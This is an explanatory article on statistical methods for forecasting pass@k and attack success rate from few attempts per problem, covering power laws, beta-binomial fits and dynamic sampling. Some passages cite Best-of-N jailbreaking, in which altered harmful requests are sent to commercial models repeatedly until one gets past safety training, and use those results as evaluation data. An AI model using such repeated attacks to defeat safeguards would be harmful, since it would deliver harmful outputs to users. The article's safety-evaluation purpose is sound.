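# Forecasting success over many attempts: beta-binomial estimates of pass@k and of rare model behaviour

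## Why success over many attempts follows a power law

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that fails at a problem once may succeed on another attempt. Evaluators therefore often report success over many attempts as well as over one. They usually use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test set. In work on capabilities, a problem might be a programming exercise, and success means a correct solution. In safety testing, a problem is a harmful request, and success means the model produced the harmful output. Researchers then call the same quantity the attack success rate at k, or ASR@k.

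Measuring pass@k directly is expensive when k is large. With 150 problems and 10,000 attempts at each, somebody must pay for and score 1.5 million model outputs. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, consider an evaluator who can make only B attempts across m problems but wants to know pass@k for a k far larger than B/m. Their method builds on a regularity that researchers noticed in 2024 and explained over the following months. Average success tends to follow a power law in the number of attempts because of how difficulty varies from problem to problem.

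### From one attempt to many

An attempt is one independent sample of a model's output on one problem, scored as a success or a failure. The chance p that an attempt at a given problem succeeds varies widely within one test set. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's code model Codex, includes three short Python exercises on which p was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for the same model.

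A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Because the attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is the product of k such factors, and so for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The exercise with p = 0.005 has a pass@k of about 0.39 at k = 100. The test set's pass@k is the average pass@k of its problems.

In practice p is unknown, and putting the observed success rate into the formula in its place gives a biased estimate. Suppose p is 0.01 and the evaluator makes ten attempts. About 90% of the time, no attempt succeeds and the formula gives 0 for every k. Otherwise, it gives nearly 1 at k = 100. The average estimate at k = 100 is about 0.10, while the true value is 0.63.

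Chen and colleagues use an estimator without this bias. If b attempts at a problem yielded s successes, the estimate is

1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k),

where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from b. The fraction is the probability that a random handful of k attempts, taken from the b that the evaluator actually made, contains no success. With ten attempts and one success, for instance, half of all handfuls of five miss the success, and the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5. Averaging over problems gives the estimate for the test set. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem and reported k up to 100.

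The estimator works only when k is at most b, because k attempts cannot be drawn from a sample of fewer than k. When k exceeds b, both C(b − s, k) and C(b, k) are zero, so the fraction is undefined. The estimator makes good use of the attempts already made, but extrapolating beyond them requires an assumption about the shape of the curve.

### The power laws of 2024

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) observed this shape in *Large Language Monkeys*, where they drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from open Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia models on mathematics and programming problems. They later released the samples as a public dataset, *Monkey Business*. Weak models gained the most. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a sample of competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Over the same increase in attempts, Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive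 programming problems.

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula described many of these curves:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the test set. When pass@k is close to 1, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the failure rate 1 − pass@k, so the formula amounts to a power law for the failures that remain. Brown and colleagues did not oversell it. They describe the fits as less exact than the well-known scaling laws for training, and on a set of formal proof problems, MiniF2F-MATH, the curve for one Llama model departed visibly from the formula.

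Later the same year, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by John Hughes, Sara Price and colleagues, reported the same pattern for attacks on safety training. They kept sending altered versions of harmful requests to commercial models until one worked. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to part of both datasets. For the Pythia models on mathematics, the exponent b rose with model size, from 0.19 for the smallest to 0.37 for the largest. For text attacks on the commercial models, it was between 0.26 and 0.49. An exponent of 0.37 means that ten times as many attempts reduce −log(pass@k) by a little more than half.

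### The puzzle

That is strangely slow progress, and Schaeffer and colleagues asked why it occurs in a paper that appeared in February 2025 and later at the machine-learning conference ICML. For a single problem, the failure rate is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If p is 0.01, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 100 attempts, but only about four in 100,000 after 1,000. The average failure rate across the set falls only as a power law, even though every problem in it behaves this way.

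A test set of three problems, with p = 0.5, 0.01 and 0.0001, is enough to see how the two facts fit together.

| Attempts (k) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | Average (pass@k) | −log(average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.17 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
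| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00002 |

The easy problem is almost always solved within ten attempts and the middle one within a thousand. Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts the average rises from 0.70 to 0.88, and all of that gain comes from the hardest problem. At each stage, the average rises because of the problems still in doubt, and these get harder as k grows. Up to k = 1,000, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the last column by about 1.7, as a power law with an exponent of 0.23 would. The average of three suitably spaced exponential curves thus looks like a power law over three orders of magnitude. The resemblance ends once the hardest problem is likely to be solved, because no harder one remains.

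Schaeffer and colleagues found the exponential fall in real data on each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. This is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because they estimated each problem's curve with the formula of Chen and colleagues. That formula uses only the counts b and s, and it falls almost exponentially in k (as long as k is well below b) no matter how the successes arose. The way Brown and colleagues collected their samples is a better reason to believe the attempts were independent, since the prompt and settings stayed the same and no attempt had access to any other. The jailbreak attempts are less clearly independent, because Hughes and colleagues attacked in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or at 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in an appendix that "independent attempts" is not quite the right phrase there, though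 they expect the effect on their results to be small.

Independence matters because correlation between attempts could also explain the power law. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already derived a power law from variation in difficulty and fitted it to the curves of Brown and colleagues, with an exponent of around 0.35. But Levi also matched the same curves, at large k, with a model in which all problems are equally hard and attempts are correlated, so that each new attempt adds less than the one before. A good fit to the average curve therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. When samples are drawn independently, however, attempts at the same problem are uncorrelated by construction, which leaves varying difficulty as the explanation.

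### What the hardest problems must look like

The three-problem example leaves open which spread of difficulties gives a true power law. Let f(p) be the density of the difficulty distribution, which describes how the values of p are spread over the problems. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

For large k, the factor (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is around 1/k or smaller, so only the left tail of the distribution, near p = 0, matters. Suppose the density there behaves like C·p^(b−1) for some positive constants C and b. Substituting u = kp then shows that the integral is approximately C·k^(−b) times the integral of u^(b−1)·e^(−u) from zero to infinity, which is the gamma function Γ(b).

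This is the first theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues. If f(p) behaves like C·p^(b−1) near zero, then for large k

−log(pass@k) ~ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. A uniform distribution of p between 0 and 1 makes an easy test. Its density is 1 everywhere, so C = 1 and b = 1, and the theorem predicts a failure rate of about 1/k. The exact answer is 1/(k + 1).

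The second theorem is the converse. If −log(pass@k) ~ A·k^(−b) for large k and the density is reasonably regular, then the density must behave like (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1) near zero. The conditions exclude a positive fraction of problems with p exactly zero, and wild oscillation near zero. The formal statement also requires the density to be continuous at zero. Read strictly, this would exclude every b below 1, where the density grows without limit near zero, and all the exponents fitted to real models above are in that range. The paper mentions monotonicity near zero as another possible condition, which does cover these cases.

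Together, the theorems mean that the exponent of the curve determines the shape of the left tail, and vice versa. The easier problems, whether p is 0.2 or 0.8, have a negligible effect on the exponent at large k. Problems that the model can never solve keep pass@k below 1 however large k is, and Levi's formula accounts for them with a ceiling on the curve.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) derive the result again in a few lines in *More Bang for the Buck*, and *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) obtains a power law for the pass@k failure rate in a linear model simple enough to solve exactly. Meir and colleagues also point out that when the exponent is below 1, which they call the common case for language models, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite. Most problems need few attempts, but the rare very hard ones need so many that the average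 diverges.

### When the tail is missing

Some distributions lack the required tail. If all problems share the same p, or if p never falls below some positive minimum, the average failure rate falls exponentially, as it does for a single problem.

In the jailbreak data, Llama 3 8B Instruct is such a case. Hughes and colleagues had noticed that its attack success rate rose faster than any power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues trace this to the missing tail. The attack succeeded on every harmful request within the limit of 10,000 attempts, so the test set held no requests with a tiny p to slow the rise of the average, as in the last row of the table above. Every finite test set of solvable problems eventually departs from a power law in this way, because its smallest p is above zero. A power law can describe such a set only over a range of k, and the experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct went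 beyond that range.

It is still unclear why left tails with the shape that produces a power law are so common. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures, neither of which they test. One is that people who build benchmarks aim for a spread of difficulty, with problems neither too easy nor too hard. The other is that a clear power law attracts researchers' attention, while a curve with no clear pattern may not. If either is right, the power law depends a good deal on how researchers choose problems and results, so a forecaster with a new test set should estimate the shape of the tail from the data rather than assume a power law.

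Schaeffer and colleagues propose to estimate the exponent b by fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates, instead of fitting a straight line to the average curve on logarithmic axes. They report that this cuts the relative error of the exponent by about a factor of ten, or equivalently needs two to four orders of magnitude less compute. These figures concern only how well each method recovers the exponent, and they come from synthetic data, for which the true exponent was known. On real data they compared the two methods only with all the available samples, and the exponents agreed closely for the mathematics problems and less closely for the jailbreaks. As Kazdan and colleagues observe, Schaeffer and colleagues did not try to predict pass@k beyond the number of attempts made. The exponent alone would not be enough for that, since it gives the slope of the curve at very large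 k but not its height or the point at which the power law begins.

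## Fitting a beta-binomial model to a few attempts per problem

Kazdan and colleagues wanted to replace two methods of forecasting the whole curve. One fits a regression to the average curve, and the other extends the distribution fit that Schaeffer and colleagues had used for the exponent. Kazdan and colleagues' estimator also fits a distribution of difficulty, but directly from the number of successes and attempts on each problem.

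### Regression on the average curve

In the most common method, an evaluator who has made 100 attempts per problem uses the estimator of Chen and colleagues to compute pass@k for values of k from 1 to 100. The evaluator then fits a straight line to these estimates on logarithmic axes by least squares and extends the line to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues raise four objections to this method.

Two of the faults concern the points on the curve. Ordinary least squares assumes independent observations with equal variance, but the estimates at different k all come from the same attempts, and their variances differ. On a single problem, every estimate is calculated from the same count of successes, so computing more of them adds no information. These faults waste data and make the usual error bars wrong, but they would bias the fitted line only slightly if the true curve were straight.

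The objections about the shape of the curve are more serious. Some test sets don't follow a power law at all, as with the jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Even when a power law holds at large k, the curve at small k may follow a different one. Kazdan and colleagues give the example of a failure rate that is the sum of two power laws, where the steeper one has by far the larger coefficient. Suppose that

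1 − pass@k = 0.9·k^(−0.5) + 0.05·k^(−0.1).

The failure rate is 95% at k = 1 and 32% at k = 10, and a power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.47. It predicts a failure rate of 1.3% at k = 10,000, where the true rate is 2.9%. At k = 1,000,000 it predicts 0.15%, but the true rate is 1.3%, because almost all the remaining failures by then come from the term that was too small to notice at the start.

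The regression that Kazdan and colleagues write down is not the one in the earlier papers, however. They fit −log(pass@k) as a linear function of log(k), which amounts to

pass@k ≈ C·k^(−a),

and they attribute this method to Brown and colleagues and to the jailbreaking work of Hughes and colleagues. Those papers used −log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b). To turn that into a straight line one has to take a further logarithm, so that log(−log(pass@k)) is linear in log(k). The difference matters a great deal for extrapolation. Since pass@k rises with k, the exponent −a in the first formula must come out positive, and the forecast then grows without limit. In the older formula pass@k equals e^(−a·k^(−b)), which stays below 1 for every k as long as a is positive.

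The two formulas can give very different forecasts for the test set of three problems from the previous section. Its true pass@k is 0.37 at k = 10, 0.55 at k = 100, 0.70 at k = 1,000 and 0.88 at k = 10,000. When fitted to the values at k = 10 and k = 100, the first formula gives 0.82 at k = 1,000 and 1.23 at k = 10,000, while the older formula gives 0.70 and 0.81.

Kazdan and colleagues report that their regression often predicted pass rates above 1, which they lowered to 1 before computing errors. The older formula cannot produce such forecasts, so the regression they printed is evidently the one they ran, not a misprint. Their comparison therefore tests the new estimator against a weaker method than the 2024 formula. The four objections apply to both versions (the two-term example, which is about the failure rate, fits the older one better). But the regression's poor results in their tests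 are weak evidence of how the original formula would have done.

### The discretised beta fit

Schaeffer and colleagues typically fitted a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and covers the interval from 0 to 1. The hardest problems complicate the fit. If a problem has had no successes in b attempts, its observed rate is 0, where a beta density is usually either zero or infinite. The data only narrow the true p to between 0 and roughly 1/b. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore chose the distribution whose probability below 1/b best matches the share of problems with no successes.

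As Kazdan and colleagues describe it, the procedure first estimates the scale parameter θ, the upper limit for p, as the largest observed success rate multiplied by (b + 1)/b. The formula resembles a standard estimator for the upper end of a uniform distribution, but they object that nothing justifies using it for a beta distribution. Even for a uniform distribution, the factor would depend on the number of problems, not on b, the number of attempts at each.

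The next step divides the interval from 0 to 1 into bins on a logarithmic scale and counts the problems whose observed rate falls into each. If bin j holds n_j problems, and a beta distribution with parameters α and β puts probability A_j in that bin, the fit chooses α and β to maximise

Σ n_j·log(A_j).

This method uses maximum likelihood, but it treats each observed rate as if it were the true p. With ten attempts, a problem with p = 0.05 has a 40% chance of at least one success, which puts it in a bin at 0.1 or higher. The likelihood doesn't account for this sampling error, which is often large when there are few attempts.

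Kazdan and colleagues also find that the discretised method puts too much weight near zero. They drew 10,000 values of p from a uniform distribution, simulated 100 attempts at each, and fitted both models. The discretised fit visibly exaggerated the left tail, while the beta-binomial fit came much closer to the true uniform distribution. They attribute the bias to the bins, which they describe as wider at small p. Logarithmic bins normally get narrower towards zero, so this explanation is puzzling. The lowest bin is an exception in a sense, because it extends to zero and so spans infinitely many orders of magnitude. The simulation is good evidence that the bias exists but leaves its cause unclear. The bias makes the test set look harder than it is, which agrees with their report that the method consistently underestimates pass@k at large k.

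### The beta-binomial likelihood

The remedy is to model the counts themselves. Suppose first that the values of p follow a beta distribution, with density

f(p) = p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β).

Here B(α, β) = Γ(α)·Γ(β)/Γ(α+β) is the beta function, which makes the total probability equal 1. The mean of p is α/(α+β). The parameter α controls the shape near zero, and β controls the shape near one. When α = β = 1, the distribution is uniform. When α is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero, so very hard problems are common.

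Given p, the number of successes s in b attempts follows a binomial distribution: its probability is C(b, s)·p^s·(1 − p)^(b−s). Since p is unknown, one averages this over the beta distribution:

Pr(s | b) = C(b, s)·∫ p^s·(1 − p)^(b−s)·f(p) dp = C(b, s)·B(α + s, β + b − s) / B(α, β).

The integral has a simple answer because multiplying a beta density by p^s·(1 − p)^(b−s) only changes its two exponents, and the beta function gives the area under any curve of that form. The result is the beta-binomial distribution.

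Problems without a success now need no special treatment, because the formula counts no successes in 300 attempts as stronger evidence of a low p than no successes in three. If problem i had s_i successes in b_i attempts, the likelihood of the whole data set is the product of Pr(s_i | b_i) over the problems, and a computer searches for the α and β that maximise it. The b_i can differ, so an evaluator can make more attempts on hard problems, which Kazdan and colleagues argue the older methods are not built for. The regression needs equal numbers of attempts to compute its average curve, and the discretised fit gives a rate from three attempts the same weight as a rate from 300.

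The evaluator needs more than one attempt on at least some problems, however, to learn anything about the spread of difficulty. If every problem gets a single attempt, the probability of success is α/(α+β) for each, and the data can determine only this ratio. A test set in which all problems have p = 0.01 would look the same as one in which 1% of the problems are trivial and the rest are impossible.

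Schaeffer and colleagues had already derived the probability of the counts under a beta distribution with a scale parameter, in an appendix. Their formula involves a hypergeometric function. Kazdan and colleagues dropped the scale parameter and based a forecast on the simpler likelihood.

### From the fit to a forecast

Under the fitted model, the probability that all k attempts at a problem fail is just Pr(0 | k). This gives the forecast directly, for any k:

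pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

One can also write the ratio as a product of k factors:

B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = [β/(α+β)] · [(β+1)/(α+β+1)] · … · [(β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)].

After j failures on a problem, the chance that the next attempt fails too is (β+j)/(α+β+j). The chance that every attempt fails is the product of these factors. If p were the same for every problem, the factors would all be equal and the product would fall exponentially with the number of attempts. Here the factors rise towards 1, because each failure makes it more likely that the problem is a hard one.

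For the behaviour at large k, write the ratio in terms of gamma functions:

B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+k)/Γ(α+β+k)].

When k is large, Γ(β+k)/Γ(α+β+k) is close to k^(−α), and therefore

pass@k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·k^(−α).

So α is the exponent of the power law, which follows from the theorems on the left tail because the density behaves like p^(α−1) near zero. Unless β is small, the failure rate is roughly (β/(β+k))^α, so the power law sets in once k is well above β, and β also determines the height of the curve.

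Levi, later a coauthor of Kazdan's paper, published this model in 2024. Levi's beta distribution describes the probability of failure, so Levi's β is the α used here, and vice versa. In Levi's fits, the parameter called β here lay between 2 and 20. Levi fitted the formula to pass@k curves that researchers had already measured, to explain their shape, whereas Kazdan and colleagues fit the distribution to a small number of attempts to predict an unmeasured curve.

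With α = 0.2 and β = 20, for example, the mean of p is 0.2/20.2, or about 0.0099. The table compares the forecast with the result if every problem had exactly that p, and with the large-k formula.

| Attempts (k) | Every problem has p = 0.0099 | Beta distribution, exact | Large-k formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | −0.81 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.14 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
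| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Under the beta distribution, the expected success rate within 1,000 attempts is 55%, whereas applying the average success rate to every problem would predict near-certain success. About half of the problems have p below 0.001, and nearly a third have p below 0.0001, while a minority of much easier problems keeps the average up. Reaching a pass@k of 90% would take 232 attempts per problem if they all had the average success rate, but about two million under the beta distribution. The exact expression is worth using because, as the last column shows, the power law is an excellent approximation at k = 10,000 but gives a meaningless value at k = 10.

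The example also shows how sensitive such a forecast is to the parameters. With α = 0.3 and β = 30, the mean of p is the same. Ten attempts at each of 100 problems would solve about eight of them under either pair of parameters, so the two pairs would be hard to tell apart with a small experiment. At k = 10,000, however, the forecast is 0.83 instead of 0.71.

### Testing the beta assumption

Estimates of pass@k for k above the observed number of attempts depend on the beta distribution having roughly the right shape. With b attempts per problem, the probabilities of the possible success counts depend on the difficulty distribution only through the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^b, while pass@k depends on the averages up to p^k. Two distributions can agree on the first b averages and differ on later ones, in which case no number of additional problems with b attempts each would be enough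 to tell which is right. For instance, a test set made up of two groups of problems could produce the curve in the two-term example, and a single beta distribution fitted at small k might miss the slower term just as the regression does. One way to loosen the assumption is to combine several beta distributions, as *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) does with up to four.

The two groups disagree about whether the model needs a scale parameter to lower the distribution's upper limit. A beta distribution extends to 1, but Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the largest p in most of their data was only about 0.01 or 0.1. They considered a scale parameter essential for a good fit, though their main example was the Kumaraswamy distribution, a close relative of the beta. Kazdan and colleagues worked out a numerically stable way to estimate the scale by maximum likelihood, but found that including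 it did not improve the forecasts.

Both can be right, since fitting the observed success rates well and forecasting well at large k are different goals. The scale parameter mostly changes the upper end of the distribution, among problems that the model solves within a few hundred attempts anyway. A large β has much the same effect because it makes high values of p rare. In the example above, only about 1% of problems have p above 0.1. A third parameter would also have to be estimated from the same scarce data. Leaving out the scale parameter therefore seems reasonable for forecasting.

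The lower end is more troublesome. A beta distribution has no lump of problems with p exactly 0, so under the fitted model pass@k always approaches 1 eventually. In safety testing this means assuming that every harmful request would succeed if somebody repeated it often enough. Suppose instead that a fraction z of the problems is impossible and the others follow a beta distribution. The probability of seeing no success in b attempts becomes

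z + (1 − z)·B(α, β + b) / B(α, β),

and the forecast becomes

pass@k = (1 − z)·[1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)].

Statisticians call this zero inflation. The factor 1 − z plays the part of the ceiling in Levi's formula.

Kazdan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated test set of 100 problems, half with p = 0.3 and half impossible. The true pass@k at k = 1,000 is 0.5. When every problem gets the same number of attempts and the budget is small, the plain beta-binomial fit cannot distinguish impossible problems from hard ones, and its forecast is too high. More attempts at the unsolved problems correct this, because a beta distribution with a very small α can approximate a lump at zero over a limited range of k. In the appendix to a revised version of their paper, they also plot forecasts from a model with an explicit lump for programming, mathematics and jailbreaking data, but the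 plain beta-binomial remains their main method.

*Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, presented by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues at ICML in 2026, independently supports including the lump at zero. They estimated pass@k on three sets of programming problems and found explicit zero inflation "particularly informative" in a setting where a large share of problems had success rates at or near zero. In their other settings, single-attempt success was generally low or generally high. The need for a lump therefore seems to depend on the test set.

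Verine and colleagues also update the forecast for each problem using its own results, which Kazdan and colleagues do not. Once α and β are known, a problem with s successes in b attempts has an updated beta distribution with parameters α + s and β + b − s. In the example with α = 0.2 and β = 20, a problem that has failed all 100 attempts so far has a 36% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000, compared with 55% for an untried problem. Averaging these updated forecasts gives an estimate for the particular problems in the test set, whereas the formula of Kazdan and colleagues describes a typical problem from the fitted distribution.

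Neither approach can establish from a few attempts that a problem is impossible. A problem with p = 0.0001 fails ten times in a row with probability 0.999 and a thousand times in a row with probability 0.90. That probability falls to 5% only after about 30,000 attempts. With fewer attempts, a higher z and a lower α can fit a long run of failures about equally well, but only the higher z puts a permanent ceiling on the forecast.

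## Dynamic sampling and the accuracy of the forecasts

Pass@k at large k depends on the hardest problems, so further attempts at a problem with p = 0.5 barely improve the forecast. Kazdan and colleagues therefore replace uniform sampling, which gives every problem the same number of attempts, with dynamic sampling, which uses the results so far to choose which problem to attempt next.

### The selection rule

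Before each attempt, the evaluator picks the problem with the fewest successes, breaking ties by fewest attempts and then at random. The choice does not depend on k or on any estimate of p.

Suppose a test set has four problems, and the model first solves A on attempt 1, B on attempt 2, C on attempt 5 and D on attempt 40. In the table, 1/5 means one success in five attempts.

| Total attempts so far | A | B | C | D | Next attempt goes to |
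|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 | B, C or D |
| 7 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 | C or D |
| 13 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 0/5 | D |
| 48 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/40 | A |

Each problem drops out at its first success, and from attempt 14 to 48 only D remains. Under uniform sampling, each problem would have had 12 attempts and D would have been left unsolved. Once every problem has a success, a second round starts with A, which has had the fewest attempts. D gets no more attempts until each of the others has either succeeded again or reached 40 attempts.

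Dynamic sampling makes no difference while the budget is smaller than the number of problems, because it attempts every problem once before giving any a second attempt.

### Why the fit survives

Choosing problems by their past results looks like a way to spoil the data, but it doesn't spoil the beta-binomial fit. The probability of the full record is a product of two kinds of factor. One is the chance of picking a particular problem, which depends only on the counts so far and a random tie-break. The other is the chance of the outcome, which is p for a success and 1 − p for a failure. Averaging over the beta distribution of p gives

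Pr(record) = (selection factors) · Π B(α + s_i, β + b_i − s_i) / B(α, β),

where the product runs over the problems. The selection factors contain neither α nor β, so the same α and β maximise this expression as would if the evaluator had fixed every b_i in advance.

Dynamic sampling can bias the raw success rate s/b. Suppose a thousand problems all have p = 0.1 and the evaluator stops at the first success on each. The rate for a problem is then 1 divided by the number of attempts it took, and the average of these rates is about 0.26. Adding more problems does not bring it closer to 0.1. A likelihood for a common p, by contrast, depends only on the totals, which are 1,000 successes in roughly 10,000 attempts, so it peaks near 0.1. A method that starts from the raw rates, as the discretised fit does, would also be biased.

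Kazdan and colleagues assume that every attempt at a problem is an independent draw with a fixed success probability p, strictly between 0 and 1. Past results may be used to choose the next problem, but not to change the attempt itself. This excludes jailbreaks that adapt to earlier refusals and programs that a model repairs after seeing error messages.

In the revised version of their paper, they add that under these conditions the forecast converges, as the number of attempts grows, to the pass@k of the best-fitting beta distribution. They call this the "pseudo-true" value, and it can differ from the true one. With unlimited attempts at the three problems from the first section, the evaluator would learn their values of p (0.5, 0.01 and 0.0001) exactly, and the best-fitting beta would have α ≈ 0.22 and β ≈ 1.25. That distribution gives a pass@k of 0.78 for k = 1,000, while the true value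 is 0.70. The convergence also depends on p being above 0 for every problem. If one problem is impossible, the rule assigns every further attempt to it once the others have succeeded, and the data on the others stop growing.

### Comparison with the best allocation

In support of the rule, Kazdan and colleagues prove a lemma about a simpler estimator, which puts each observed rate s/b into the formula for pass@k and averages over the problems. When b is large, the variance that a problem contributes is proportional to

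k²·p·(1 − p)^(2k−1) / b.

One more attempt at a problem reduces its contribution by roughly that expression divided by b again. For a fixed budget, the total variance is smallest when this reduction is the same for every problem, which happens when

b ∝ √(p·(1 − p)^(2k−1)).

This allocation peaks where the derivative of the logarithm of p·(1 − p)^(2k−1) is zero. There 1/p = (2k − 1)/(1 − p), so p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, the most attempts should go to problems with p = 0.0005, each of which has a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. A problem with p = 0.01 should get about 1/3,000 as many attempts as one at the peak, because 1,000 attempts are almost certain to solve it. A problem with p = 0.00001 should get about a quarter as many as one at the peak.

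The lemma is only loosely connected to the method, because it requires the evaluator to know every p beforehand and concerns an estimator that Kazdan and colleagues do not use. The variance formula also holds only if the error in s/b is small compared with 1/k. At the peak this requires b to be well above k/2, and when b is that large there is hardly any need to extrapolate. Kazdan and colleagues conjecture that adaptive sampling also reduces the variance of the beta-binomial forecast, but leave the analysis to future work. They show that, on the jailbreak data, the problems chosen by dynamic sampling match the optimal spread of difficulty much better than those chosen by uniform sampling.

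The optimal allocation makes no attempts on impossible problems (p = 0), because the simple estimator is always exactly right for them. But an evaluator who doesn't know p has to make attempts to find out, and the rule keeps sampling any problem that has had no success.

The benefit is clear in the simulated test set from the previous section, which has 50 problems at p = 0.3 and 50 impossible ones. The optimal allocation would absurdly give every attempt to the easy half. Under the rule, the easy half needs about 170 attempts for its first successes, and the impossible half gets the rest. With a budget of 10,000 attempts, each impossible problem receives about 197 instead of the 100 under uniform sampling. Longer runs of failure make it less plausible that the problems are merely hard rather than impossible. A problem with p = 0.003, which 1,000 attempts would probably solve, fails 100 times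 in a row with probability 0.74 and 197 times in a row with probability 0.55. Kazdan and colleagues report that the forecast for k = 1,000 approached the true value of 0.5 quickly under dynamic sampling and only slowly under uniform sampling.

### Accuracy on recorded attempts

In their main experiments, Kazdan and colleagues replayed recorded attempts from the work on repeated sampling and jailbreaking described in the first section, rather than querying models. They used 100 to 200 problems from each of MATH (competition mathematics), Code Contests (competitive programming) and AdvBench (harmful requests), with three to six models per set. The older methods received the same number of recorded attempts for every problem, while the new method drew attempts from the same records using the selection rule. The researchers calculated the reference value of pass@k from all 10,000 recorded attempts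 per problem, although the figure of 10,000 is doubtful for the jailbreaks because Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once an attempt had succeeded.

The measure of accuracy was the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between forecast and reference. The new method had the lowest MSE at almost every budget and every k, and for some models its MSE was less than a tenth of the other methods'. Because the errors are squared, a tenfold reduction means that the typical gap shrank by a factor of about three. Part of the advantage over regression comes from the weaker formula used for regression in the comparison.

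The two versions of the paper disagree about the range of these tests. The first, from October 2025, lists total budgets from 10 to 10,000 attempts, and gives k as 10 to 1,000 in one place and 100 to 10,000 in another. The revision of November 2026 lists 10 to 1,000 for both. The difference matters for both small budgets and large k. With a budget of 100 and more than 100 problems, no problem gets a second attempt, so the counts can determine only the average of p. At k = 10,000 the reference is unreliable because it depends on whether each problem was solved at least once in 10,000 attempts, and a problem with p = 0.0001 has only a 63% chance of that.

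All the recorded attempts date from 2024. Current models would find far fewer MATH problems hard, so their difficulty distributions could have quite different shapes. These experiments don't show how well a beta distribution would fit those shapes.

### Which of the two changes helps

The main experiments compare a new estimator using new sampling with old estimators using old sampling, so they can't show how much each change contributes. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of the sampling alone is hard to isolate on their real data because, when most problems are hard, few drop out early and both sampling methods allocate the budget almost identically.

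They therefore used simulations. In one, they drew a value of p for each of 64 problems from a uniform distribution and forecast pass@k at k = 1,000 from a total of 256 attempts, an average of four per problem.

| Method | MSE | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Discretised fit, uniform sampling | 0.030 | 0.17 |
| Beta-binomial fit, uniform sampling | 0.000017 | 0.004 |
| Beta-binomial fit, dynamic sampling | 0.000006 | 0.002 |

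Replacing the estimator reduced the MSE by a factor of nearly 1,800, and changing the sampling reduced it by a further factor of about three. The estimator mattered far more in this test, but the test favours the new estimator because the uniform distribution is itself a beta distribution. The test is also very easy. The exact pass@k for this distribution is 0.999, so forecasting 1 without making any attempts would give a squared error of 0.000001. The error of the discretised fit is striking on such an easy test.

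Apart from such uniform spreads, dynamic sampling helped most when there were a few very hard problems and many easy ones. In one simulation, a single problem had p = 0.0001 and all the others had p between 0.1 and 0.3. Dynamic sampling then needs only a few attempts for each easy problem and uses almost all its attempts on the hard one. It did not do clearly worse than uniform sampling in any of the simulations.

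### Tests by other researchers

An outlier of this kind appeared in real data when Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, tested the beta-binomial fit on the records of Brown and colleagues. They fitted it to the success counts expected from 64 attempts per problem, removing the noise that comes from having few problems, and forecast the failure rate 1 − pass@k at k = 1,000. They compared the forecast with a reference based on all 10,000 attempts, adding half a success and half a failure to each problem's record so that no p was exactly zero.

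| Test set and model | Reference failure rate | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 0.066 | 0.087 |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| Code Contests, Llama 3 70B | 0.681 | 0.723 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.0021 | 0.00001 |

In the first three rows, the forecasts of pass@k are one to four percentage points too low. The reference for Code Contests is uncertain by about the same amount, because 87 of the 140 problems had no success in 10,000 attempts, and without the added half-successes the failure rate would be 0.713.

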